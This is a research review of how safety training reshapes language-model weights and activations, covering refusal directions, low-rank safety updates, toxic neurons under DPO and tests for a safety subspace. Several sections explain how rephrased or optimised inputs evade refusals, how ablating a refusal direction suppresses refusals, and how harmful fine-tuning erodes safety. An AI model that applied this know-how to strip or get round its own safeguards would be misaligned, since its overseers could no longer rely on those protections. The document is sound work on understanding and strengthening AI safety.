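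The main removal and patching experiments used open models with between 7 and 13 billion weights, and Wei and colleagues warn that models trained with other data and methods may behave differently. The experiments also mostly measure whether models refuse openly harmful requests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, concludes that localisation is evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but not that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. Recognising a dangerous request in an unfamiliar form, or leaving one hazardous detail out of an otherwise useful answer, may depend on much more of the network.

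Finally, Wei and colleagues computed every score from the aligned model alone, so their experiments cannot show which weights safety training changed. Li and Kim are careful to write that safety alignment relies on its critical units but is "not constructed by" them. Chen and colleagues compared models from before and after safety training, but their training method allowed only MLP neurons to change. Finding out what ordinary safety training does to the weights requires comparing a model before and after training that could change any of them.

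## The view that safety training adds a small transformation that acts on unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues made this comparison in 2024. They trained a small model themselves, so they had its weights from before and after safety training and knew everything in its training data. They concluded that safety training leaves most of the model's processing unchanged and adds to the MLP layers a transformation that acts mainly on unsafe inputs.

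### An artificial language with unsafe requests

A request like "design a bomb" combines a task with an object, and neither is unsafe by itself, since someone can design a bicycle or read about the history of bombs. Jain and colleagues imitated this structure with an artificial language. The objects are strings of 15 to 25 tokens, generated by a probabilistic grammar that starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with randomly chosen others until only ordinary tokens remain. The tasks are twelve special tokens, each standing for a fixed rule that replaces every token with another. Each input contains two task tokens and a string, and the correct answer applies both rules to the whole string. If one rule turns p into q and the other turns q into s, each p in the string becomes s.

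Safety training used ten of the twelve tasks. Two are always safe, two are always unsafe, and the other six are safe with strings from one part of the grammar and unsafe with strings from another. The model's response therefore has to depend on both the task and the string. An input counts as unsafe if both of its tasks are unsafe for its string. The correct response is then a "null token" repeated in every output position, which stands in for a refusal.

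The model has about three million weights in six blocks. After learning the grammar and the tasks, it received 10,000 steps of safety training by one of three methods: supervised safety fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning. In DPO and unlearning, the completed task serves as the worse answer to an unsafe input. All the safety-trained models were at least 98.6 per cent accurate on safe inputs and gave the null token on unsafe ones at least 99.6 per cent of the time.

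The methods differed in how much unsafe behaviour they left in the model. Jain and colleagues also scored how accurately each model could still complete the task on unsafe inputs. At the higher of two learning rates (the size of the training steps), accuracy was 5 per cent after unlearning, 12 per cent after DPO and 52 per cent after supervised training. These figures and the null-token scores can add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because the test supplied the earlier tokens of whichever answer it was scoring. Supervised training probably removed less of the behaviour because its objective does not include the harmful answer.

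To check their findings on real models, they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with the chat versions Meta trained from them. They used 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions in the same task-and-object form, writing some by hand and generating the rest with GPT-4.

### Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters

In each block, the researchers averaged the activations for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs to get two centres. They then scored every input:

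τ = distance to the unsafe centre − distance to the safe centre

An input that lies 5 units from the unsafe centre and 2 from the safe one scores 5 − 2 = 3. After safety training, safe inputs tended to have positive scores and unsafe inputs negative ones, and the gap was widest in the later blocks. DPO and unlearning produced a wider gap than supervised training. An algorithm that sorts activations into two groups without using labels also recovered the safe and unsafe groups in the later blocks. The Llama chat models also had separate clusters, but the Llama-2 base model did not.

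The two clusters also have different shapes. Jain and colleagues measured how the activations in each cluster spread around its centre, and split this spread into perpendicular directions. After DPO, the top direction in the unsafe cluster accounted for about 62 per cent of that cluster's spread, compared with 12 per cent for the top direction in the safe cluster. Training had stretched the unsafe cluster along one line and left the safe cluster's shape largely unchanged.

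Some of this clustering would appear in any model that gives the same answer to all unsafe inputs. The activations in the last block determine the next token, so if that token is always the same, the activations probably have to be similar in some respect. Because the clusters alone don't show how the model tells the inputs apart, Jain and colleagues also examined the weights.

### What the update reads and writes

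An example with three dimensions shows the mechanism they propose. Let W be a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW the update:

```
W = | 2  0  0 |        ΔW = | 0  0  0 |
    | 0  1  0 |             | 0  0  0 |
    | 0  0  0 |             | 0  0  3 |
```

In a toy example, a safe input is (1, 1, 0) and an unsafe input is (1, 1, 1). Before training, the matrix W gives the output (2, 1, 0) for both, because the third input number doesn't affect its output. After training, the matrix is W + ΔW, which still gives (2, 1, 0) for the safe input but gives (2, 1, 3) for the unsafe one. A later layer can now produce a refusal whenever the third number of the output is large.

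The safe output stays the same because ΔW depends only on the third input coordinate, which is zero for the safe input. ΔW also changes only the third output coordinate. W always leaves that coordinate at zero, so any nonzero value there must come from the update. If ΔW had instead added its 3 to the first output coordinate, the unsafe input would give (5, 1, 0). W gives the same output for the harmless input (2.5, 1, 0), so later layers could not distinguish the two inputs.

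Jain and colleagues describe the update as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of W's transpose, which contains the output directions W cannot write to. This does not erase the inputs. In the example, the unsafe input keeps its old output of 2 and 1 and gains a third component.

They looked for this pattern in the last two of the model's six blocks, mainly in the first MLP matrix. For each of the update's main output directions, they calculated how much of it lies outside the space spanned by the old matrix's outputs, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The values were very high, but this matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would score about √(576/768), or 0.87, so high values are expected from almost any update.

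The comparison with a control is more informative. The researchers trained another copy of the model further on ordinary instructions, without null tokens, and a smaller part of its update fell outside the old matrix's reach. They found the same pattern in the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192. The shape of this matrix does not explain the result, because it has enough inputs to reach every output direction. For this matrix, "outside its reach" means in directions so weak that they fall below the 99 per cent cut-off for rank.

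The update's response to each input was measured by taking the activation entering the layer at the position just before the first output token, scaling it to length 1, and computing its dot product with each of the update's input directions. Unsafe inputs produced a strong response along the top few directions, and safe inputs produced almost none. This difference was larger for DPO than for supervised training. Much of the response came from a subset of neurons whose weights line up with the strongest input direction.

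The effect also builds up through the network. Safety training moved the activations for unsafe inputs outside the space they had previously occupied, and moved them further in deeper layers. It moved the activations for safe inputs much less. Llama-2 showed the same difference.

The evidence from Llama's weights is harder to interpret because Meta never released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training alone. Jain and colleagues therefore had to subtract the base model from the chat model, so the difference includes what the model learned about following instructions. Most of this difference also lies outside the range of the base weights' outputs, but without a control, it is unclear how much of that comes from safety training. The finding that the update itself responds selectively to unsafe inputs comes from the small model, which is about one two-thousandth the size of Llama-2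 7B.

The choice of layers also limits the conclusion. Jain and colleagues concentrated on the last two blocks, where the clusters were clearest, and analysed MLP weights rather than attention weights. They showed that these MLP layers acquire a selective transformation, but safety training may also have changed the attention layers or the earlier blocks in ways that matter for refusal.

### Less sensitivity to small changes

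Safety training also made the output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. Jain and colleagues measured this sensitivity with the local Lipschitz constant, which is the size of the gradient of the top token's score with respect to the input. For unsafe inputs, the constant fell more after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training.

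The researchers point out that this low sensitivity is reasonable because the approved answers to unsafe inputs hardly vary. A model can give one fixed answer to a whole class of inputs without tracking their details. Low sensitivity should also make it harder to find a small change that prevents a refusal, and attacks succeeded less often against the models trained with DPO and unlearning.

### Scaling the update up and down

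If ΔW carries the safety behaviour, then adding only part of it should give a partly safe model, and adding more than all of it might give a safer one. Jain and colleagues tested this by setting the weights to

W + αΔW

where α = 0 is the model before safety training and α = 1 is the model after it. Values in between interpolate, and values above 1 extrapolate. In the three-dimensional example, suppose that a later layer refuses when the third output is greater than 2. The table shows the third output for the two earlier inputs and for a borderline one:

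| α | Safe (1, 1, 0) | Unsafe (1, 1, 1) | Borderline (1, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The trained model (α = 1) refuses the unsafe input but fails to refuse the borderline one. At α = 1.5, it refuses both and still answers the safe input. In a real model, some safe inputs would also have a small third component, so raising α far enough would make the model refuse harmless requests.

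Jain and colleagues tried values of α up to 1.5. The distance between the safe and unsafe clusters grew steadily with α, both in the small model and between Llama-2 7B and its chat version. For supervised safety fine-tuning, values above 1 made the model more resistant to inputs designed to bypass its refusals, with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. Jain and colleagues found no such improvement for DPO or unlearning. Adding an update learned by a stronger method also made the supervised model more resistant, so updates from different methods seem at least partly interchangeable.

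*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated the update in a full-sized model, Llama-2-7B, after training the base model with DPO on 65,600 human preference examples. The paper used singular value decomposition to split the update to each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Adding the six strongest pieces per matrix to the base model brought its attack success rate to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. A matrix in this model can have thousands of pieces, so this is good evidence that the part of the update needed for refusal has low rank, but it doesn't show that few weights changed.

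They then added the six pieces again, multiplied by 1.25, and tested whether the model's refusals survived later fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, the attack success rate was 7 per cent with this extrapolation and 52 per cent without it. Extrapolation lowered the rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered two model families, two amounts of safety data and three kinds of later training. Some reductions were small, such as from 69 to 66 per cent for one Mistral model.

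Too much extrapolation made the models produce nonsense, and this happened sooner when Perin and colleagues scaled up the whole update instead of only its strongest pieces. They suspect that the weaker pieces are mostly noise. Their results don't contradict the lack of improvement that Jain and colleagues found with DPO, because Jain's group tested resistance to adversarial inputs, while Perin's group tested whether safety survives more training.

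### Harmful inputs that the update misses

Safety-trained models still answer some harmful requests, particularly those that mix harmful and harmless tasks or take a form missing from the safety data, such as another language. Jain and colleagues created artificial versions of both kinds, along with inputs optimised to prevent refusal, and examined the ones that got past the safety training.

These inputs produced activations closer to those of safe inputs than ordinary unsafe inputs did. The kinds that succeeded most often were the most similar to safe inputs. The update affected them about as weakly as it affected safe inputs, so the model processed them as it would have before safety training. In the three-dimensional example, such an input might be (1, 1, 0.1), where the transformation still works but has little effect because the component it acts on is small.

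This account explains how a model can refuse nearly every plainly harmful request and still fail to refuse a rephrased one. It may also explain why extrapolation did not help the models trained with DPO and unlearning. Multiplying a response of 0.3 by 1.5 gives 0.45, far below the threshold of 2. But the evidence is largely a correlation between similar activations and missed refusals, and even if activations are similar where the researchers measured them, the model may still detect the harm elsewhere.

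Other experiments suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises work from 2025 that found separate activation directions for harmfulness and refusal. The harmfulness direction appears at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the tokens that follow. When an adversarial prompt suppressed the refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful. The two accounts are compatible if one part of the network carries a strong signal of harm but the connection to the part that triggers refusal passes on only a weak one.

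### The earlier "wrapper" result

The idea that fine-tuning adds a thin layer of new behaviour goes back to *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only changes how the model uses it. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b. Strings in the fine-tuning data often had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

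Fine-tuning appears to have added something like a small transformation to the model. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons from the fine-tuned model, it could count a's again and became worse at counting b's. They could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activations with a simple classifier. They called the added part a wrapper because the old ability remained underneath. The effect was clearest when fine-tuning used small steps and the shortcut was available. With larger steps and no shortcut, fine-tuning changed the model's internal processing more.

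They also trained models to write short children's stories, then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. One of these models put a twist in only 12 per cent of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model put twists in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent. After 300 steps, the shares were 69 and 44 per cent. Fine-tuning had evidently left much of the first model's ability to write twists intact.

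These experiments did not involve refusals, and the counting wrapper changed the answer to every input. The transformation in the 2024 study acts only on unsafe inputs. The studies share the claim that fine-tuning leaves the original ability in place. If this is true of safety training, a model that refuses to write a scam email still has the ability to write one.

### One refusal direction or several

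Studies of activations also provide evidence that refusal depends on a simple signal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from a chat model's activations sharply reduced its refusals of harmful requests, and that adding the direction made the model refuse harmless ones. These results fit well with an update that moves unsafe inputs along one main direction, but they do not show which weights produce that direction or whether safety training created it.

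Later studies found more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These regions had up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The direction calculated in the earlier work is therefore probably one of many with a similar effect.

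Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, came closest to repeating the 2024 comparison on a large model. They further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse disguised harmful requests, then fitted a linear map that predicts each activation after training from the activation before it. The map's main directions show how training shifted the model's internal representations. With supervised training, one direction accounted for nearly all of the shift in the first ten layers. The number of important directions then rose, peaking around layer 20.

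The strongest direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker ones responded to features such as fictional framing or role-play. When Pan and colleagues removed one of these weaker directions, the model could no longer refuse one family of disguised requests but could still refuse the others. Safety training had apparently taught the model a general refusal signal and several detectors for particular disguises. Meta had already trained this model for safety, so the experiment shows the effect of extra training, which may differ from that of the original safety training. Pan and colleagues expect more varied training data to produce more directions.

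Another complication is that models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These included refusals to assist with crime and replies to requests that lacked necessary information or needed abilities the model did not have. The cosine similarity between two of these directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

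Yet adding any of the 11 directions to the activations had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. With Gemma 2, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of each. Rates that high left little room for differences between directions, but Joad and colleagues also tried weaker settings and found a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The wording of the refusals did differ, with some directions leading to statements about illegality and others to expressions of confusion.

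Removing directions showed clearer differences. Without the safety direction, the model rarely refused unsafe requests but still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that different refusals share a common core but also have components of their own. A single direction can therefore control refusal even though the model represents refusal in a more complicated way. The same caution applies to the 2024 study, where the leading direction accounted for about 62 per cent of the unsafe cluster's spread and the remaining 38 per cent may also have mattered.

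### The null token and repetitive refusals

The artificial task is much simpler than real refusal training because every unsafe input has the same one-token answer, the null token. A real model has to write a sentence, often one that refers to the request, and may offer an alternative. The concentrated update may therefore come from the uniform answer in the artificial task rather than from safety training in general.

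Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, gives a reason to suspect the answer. At the end of a transformer, each token in the vocabulary has a vector w, and the model gives a token a high score when the final activation points along its vector. Suppose that the approved refusal begins with token r. The gradient of the training loss for the first token, with respect to the final activation, is then

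g = −wᵣ + (average of all token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities)

Training moves the activation against this gradient, and so towards wᵣ. This direction depends on the refusal's first token, so the unsafe examples all push the activation the same way only if their refusals begin with the same token.

Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 3, 0 and 0 give a stable rank of 1, while strengths of 2, 2 and 2 give 3. For the table of each refusal's intended first token, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1, the lowest possible value, if all refusals start with the same token, as they do with the null token. It is 1.25 if 80 per cent of them do, and 4 if four first tokens are equally common.

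The opening tokens are only the target of training, and the rest of the network could weaken their effect. Labunets found that much of this effect survives in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. When the openings were more varied, the gradients and the resulting changes in activations had higher stable ranks. More varied openings also made it harder to suppress refusals by removing a single direction. The study covers one small model, and the theory applies only to the first token of the answer, but the results suggest that the shape of the refusal signal depends partly on how repetitive the training answers are.

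The single dominant direction in the 2024 study is therefore probably due in part to the null token. The result may still hold for models like Llama 2, whose refusals also tend to begin with the same few words. It is less likely to hold for models trained to give varied answers that leave out the dangerous details, as in OpenAI's newer method. The safety updates in those models may involve many more directions.

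## The view that safety is spread out and shares its directions with ordinary learning

The case for distributed safety rests on two claims. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO works through small shifts in every MLP neuron, and Ponkshe and colleagues argue that safety has no directions of its own. Either claim could be true without the other, because a behaviour could depend on every neuron in a model and still have its own direction, or depend on only ten neurons, all of which are also used for arithmetic.

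### The toxic-neuron account

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had proposed a simpler explanation, that DPO makes a model less toxic by reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons. They studied GPT-2 medium, an older model with 355 million weights, and Llama-2 7B. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's final-layer activations to distinguish toxic comments from others, with 94 per cent accuracy. The probe consists mainly of a vector, w, and scores text as more toxic the further its activations point along w.

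They then searched the MLP layers for neurons whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as w. Many of the closest matches raise the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting one such vector from GPT-2's final layer reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.31. Running DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences reduced it to 0.21.

DPO barely changed the weights of the toxic neurons, but the neurons activated less afterwards. In GPT-2, this happened because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. A neuron activates when the residual stream x has a positive dot product with the neuron's input vector k. For example, if k is (1, 0) and x is (0.5, 2), the dot product is 0.5 and the neuron activates. If earlier layers shift x by (−0.6, 0), the dot product falls to −0.1 and the neuron barely activates.

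The shift came from many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons are inactive on any given input, and GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative value instead of zero. DPO moved their output vectors slightly in the opposite direction to the shift, and the negative activations reversed the sign of this change. For example, a change of −0.02 in an output vector, multiplied by an activation of −0.1, adds 0.002 to the residual stream. Thousands of these small contributions together can move the stream away from the toxic neurons.

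Lee and colleagues did not find this pattern in Llama-2. Each neuron's activation in its MLP layers is the product of two values, one of which acts as a gate. DPO lowered both values for the toxic neurons.

The toxic-neuron account was only partly a claim about localisation, because the few neurons that were silenced were silenced by tiny weight changes spread across the layers. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were so diffuse because DPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. The training in the 2023 "wrapper" experiments had no such penalty, which might explain why its changes were more localised. This is a conjecture, since Lee and colleagues did not train a model without the penalty for comparison.

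### Measuring what each neuron adds

Yang and colleagues, who include the earlier study's first author, tested whether lowering the toxic neurons' activations is enough to account for DPO's effect on toxicity. If it is, setting those neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does. They tested GPT-2 medium and three larger pretrained models, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate probe for each.

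They measured a neuron's contribution to toxicity by projecting its output onto the probe:

contribution = m (v · w) / ‖w‖

Here m is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector and ‖w‖ is the length of w. The activation is an average over 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text and over the 20 tokens the model writes after each. Comparing a neuron's contribution before and after DPO shows whether training moved it towards or away from toxicity.

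Because both m and v · w can be negative, a neuron can become less toxic in four ways. The table gives an invented example of each, followed by a neuron that becomes more toxic. The probe has length 1.

| Output vector | v · w | Activation before | Activation after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| toxic | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
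| anti-toxic | −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| anti-toxic | −0.6 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| toxic | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The total contribution falls from 0.39 to 0.31, because the first four neurons lower it by 0.11 and the fifth raises it by 0.03. Lee and colleagues' account covers only neurons like the first, which push towards toxic words when active.

### Patching the toxic neurons

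In their main test, Yang and colleagues used activation patching, running the original model with the activations of selected neurons fixed at their average values after DPO. The Detoxify classifier then scored the toxicity of the resulting text from 0 to 1. In one condition they patched the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the probe, and in another they patched every neuron that DPO had moved away from toxicity.

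| | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 24% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 3.1% |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 121% | 94% | 117% | 85% |

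The toxic neurons account for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, so quieting them cannot be the main way that DPO works. The estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, switched off the most toxic neurons and attributed 31.8 per cent of the reduction to them, which is still less than half.

However, 256 neurons are only 0.06 per cent of the MLP neurons in Mistral-7B, so if they produce a sixth of the effect, they matter far more than typical neurons. They seem to contribute to the effect, but less than the toxic-neuron account implies.

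### Small shifts in every neuron

DPO hardly changed the neurons' output vectors. Their cosine similarity before and after training was 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees. But the small weight changes accumulated and altered activations throughout the MLP layers. The average shift in a neuron's activation ranged from 0.7 per cent in Llama to 16.7 per cent in Mistral.

In GPT-2, 58 per cent of neurons shifted away from toxicity, but in the three larger models only 52 to 53 per cent did. The rest shifted towards it. The net fall in toxicity was small compared with the total shift in either direction.

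In the larger models, each of the four groups of neurons that moved away from toxicity makes up 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Yang and colleagues patched the groups cumulatively. In Llama, patching the toxic neurons with positive activations, about 61,000 of them, produced 3 per cent of DPO's effect. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations doubled the number of patched neurons and raised the share to 12 per cent. Adding a third group raised it to 41 per cent, and patching all four, about 239,000 neurons, raised it to 85 per cent.

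This is the best evidence in the study for a distributed mechanism, but GPT-2 gave a different result. Its first group contains only about 4,000 neurons, 4 per cent of the total, and patching them produced 41 per cent of the effect. DPO apparently spreads its effect more widely in some models than in others.

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. The invented example shows how this can happen, since copying only the first four neurons lowers the total by 0.11, while the full training lowers it by 0.08. When Yang and colleagues instead patched the neurons that had moved towards toxicity, toxicity rose above that of the original models. Patching the four groups also made the text slightly worse. In GPT-2, the score for how closely the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real ones fell to 0.170, compared with 0.195 after DPO.

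The researchers chose the neurons in the four groups by their effect, which makes the groups' success less surprising. If DPO had changed every activation at random, about half of the neurons would have moved away from toxicity, and copying only those changes would probably have made the text less toxic. Much of the shift may be random. The correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed and how closely its output vector matches the probe was practically zero in all four models, and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random.

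A further experiment shows that tiny, coordinated shifts are enough to reduce toxicity. Without using any information from DPO, the researchers changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons in the original models by 1 per cent each, always in the less toxic direction according to the probe. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models, again with some loss of text quality.

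So a diffuse change can produce the whole effect, but it is less clear that DPO needs all of that change. The study patched either 256 neurons or whole groups, so a set of intermediate size might be enough. Chen and colleagues recovered most of the effect of safety training with the 20,000 neurons whose activations had changed most, whereas the 256 toxic neurons were chosen because their output vectors best matched the probe. Patching the 20,000 neurons that moved furthest away from toxicity would be a fairer comparison.

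The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues tried three directions instead, roughly corresponding to swearing, mild insults and sexual language. About three quarters of the neurons then counted as toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another, so the grouping no longer worked.

Toxicity may be more diffuse than refusal. A model can choose an abusive word at any point in a text, so training has to adjust many predictions in many contexts. A refusal depends largely on one decision at the start of the answer, which fits the dominant refusal direction that Pan and colleagues found. The models in the toxicity study had no instruction training and were continuing text, so there were no refusals to study.

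### Looking for a safety subspace

Even if safety training changes every weight a little, those changes might all lie along a few directions that serve only safety. Several methods for protecting a model during later training assume that such directions exist. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five models: Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

They start from the alignment update, Δ_A, the developer's finished model minus the base model, and take its k strongest output directions in each weight matrix. If the columns of U are these directions, the matrix

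P = U Uᵀ

projects anything onto the subspace that they span.

Next they fine-tune the finished model on new data to obtain a task update, Δ_T. They split this update into the part that lies in the alignment subspace, P Δ_T, and the part outside it, (I − P) Δ_T. Adding either part alone to the finished model gives a new model to test. The useful training data are 20,000 mathematics problems, and the harmful data are 4,000 unsafe questions and answers from the BeaverTails dataset.

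The energy of an update is the sum of its squared entries, and the researchers record how much of it survives the projection. Take this update:

```
Δ_T = | 3  0 |
      | 0  4 |
```

If the alignment subspace contains only the direction (1, 0), projecting the vector (3, 4) onto it keeps the 3 and discards the 4. The projection retains 9 of the 25 units of energy (squared length), or 36 per cent.

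One control uses k directions picked at random from the alignment update instead of its strongest ones, and the other uses the strongest directions of a random matrix. If the strongest alignment directions are specially connected to safety, they should behave differently from both controls.

### Projecting useful and harmful updates

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues projected the useful and the harmful updates separately onto subspaces of different sizes. For every kind of subspace, the energy retained rose in proportion to the number of directions, so a quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy. Neither update was concentrated in the strongest alignment directions.

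However, the same amount of energy had more effect in those directions. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions, as percentages calculated from the published scores. "Random" means directions picked at random from the alignment update.

| Model | Gain in mathematics, strongest | Gain in mathematics, random | Rise in harmfulness, strongest | Rise in harmfulness, random |
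|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

The strongest directions made harmful training more effective in all five models and useful training more effective in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that changes along these directions have a large effect on behaviour in general, whether the training data teach mathematics or harmful answers.

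This conclusion fits the two smallest models best. In Llama-2 7B, the strongest directions retained over three times as much of the rise in harmfulness as random ones, but only a third more of the gain in mathematics. Their advantage was also larger for harmful training than for mathematics in the two larger Qwen models. The mathematics figures are imprecise, because the full gain in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model was only seven percentage points and one point is 14 per cent of that. Still, the alignment directions may have some connection with safety beyond their general sensitivity.

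The harmful update had little effect when the researchers kept only the part of it along the strongest 1 per cent of directions, which is about 40 in most of Llama-2 7B's matrices. Harmfulness rose from 1.74 to 1.81 on the five-point scale, compared with a rise to 3.41 for the full update. Perin and colleagues found that the six strongest pieces of a DPO update were enough to make a base model refuse. The two studies used different updates, but it seems possible for training to add safety along a few directions and for later training to weaken it along many others.

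Most of the training that turns a base model into a finished one has nothing to do with safety, so the strongest alignment directions are unlikely to serve safety alone. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with safety updates, which they made by fine-tuning the base versions of the two Llama models on safe answers only, and found the same pattern.

These safety-tuned models are a weak test, though, because the training did not make them very safe. Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. The safety-tuned models also solved only 2 to 3 per cent of the mathematics problems, so they had little mathematical ability to preserve. An update that produces reliable refusals might have a different structure.

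### Filtering harmful training data out of an update

The second experiment is closer to a practical defence. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each finished model on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful examples, then tried to remove the harmful part of the update by discarding its components along the strongest alignment directions. If the harmful part lay along those directions, discarding them would sharply reduce harmfulness and preserve mathematical ability.

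The researchers report that removing the alignment directions reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random ones, with no compensating advantage in safety. They conclude that this kind of filtering makes a model safer only by making it proportionally less useful.

The published tables for this experiment probably show the results of keeping the part of the update inside the subspace, although the text describes removing it. The captions describe a "parallel" projection, the paper's term for keeping that part. The scores also rise as the fraction of directions grows, as expected if the fraction is the share kept.

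Read this way, these results support the broader claim that no simple filter works reliably, although the gain in mathematics and the rise in harmfulness are not strictly proportional. Keeping the strongest half of the directions in Llama-2 7B preserved half of the gain but only 31 per cent of the rise. Doing the same in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model preserved only a seventh of the gain but 45 per cent of the rise. In Llama-2, a random half of the directions did at least as well as the strongest half, so even the favourable result does not point to a safety subspace.

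Ponkshe and colleagues also checked whether the projections had damaged the models or made them refuse everything, since either could distort the harmfulness scores. In the two smaller Qwen models, MMLU accuracy stayed within about one percentage point across all settings, and the models refused at most 6 per cent of harmless requests.

They then tried projecting one layer at a time, in ten layers of the smallest Qwen model. No layer separated safety from ordinary learning.

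### Measuring the overlap between updates

Safety might still have its own subspace somewhere other than the strongest alignment directions. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with one another. They reasoned that alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so if a safety subspace exists, both should use it and mathematics training mostly should not.

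Their measure is called mode subspace overlap. For each of two updates, it takes the smallest number of output directions that hold a chosen share of the energy. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be matrices whose columns are the k₁ and k₂ directions selected in this way, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others in the same matrix. The overlap is then

MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular.

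Suppose that the weights write to four output coordinates. One update uses the first and second, and another uses the second and third:

```
Q₁ = | 1  0 |     Q₂ = | 0  0 |     Q₁ᵀQ₂ = | 0  0 |
     | 0  1 |          | 1  0 |             | 1  0 |
     | 0  0 |          | 0  1 |
     | 0  0 |          | 0  0 |
```

The squared entries of the last matrix sum to 1, and dividing by 2 gives an overlap of 0.5. The expected overlap between random subspaces is max(k₁, k₂)/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5, so the two updates overlap no more than expected by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap of two random planes is only 0.0005, so a value of 0.5 would be strong evidence of a common structure.

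Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The largest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. The overlap between the alignment and harmful updates was never the largest in any layer of any model, though one would expect it to be if a safety subspace existed. In the safety-tuned models, the useful update overlapped most with the safety update, and the harmful update overlapped much less with the safety update.

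Ponkshe and colleagues interpret the common directions as a general "learning subspace" that training uses regardless of what the data contain. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they describe safety as "highly entangled with the general learning components of the model".

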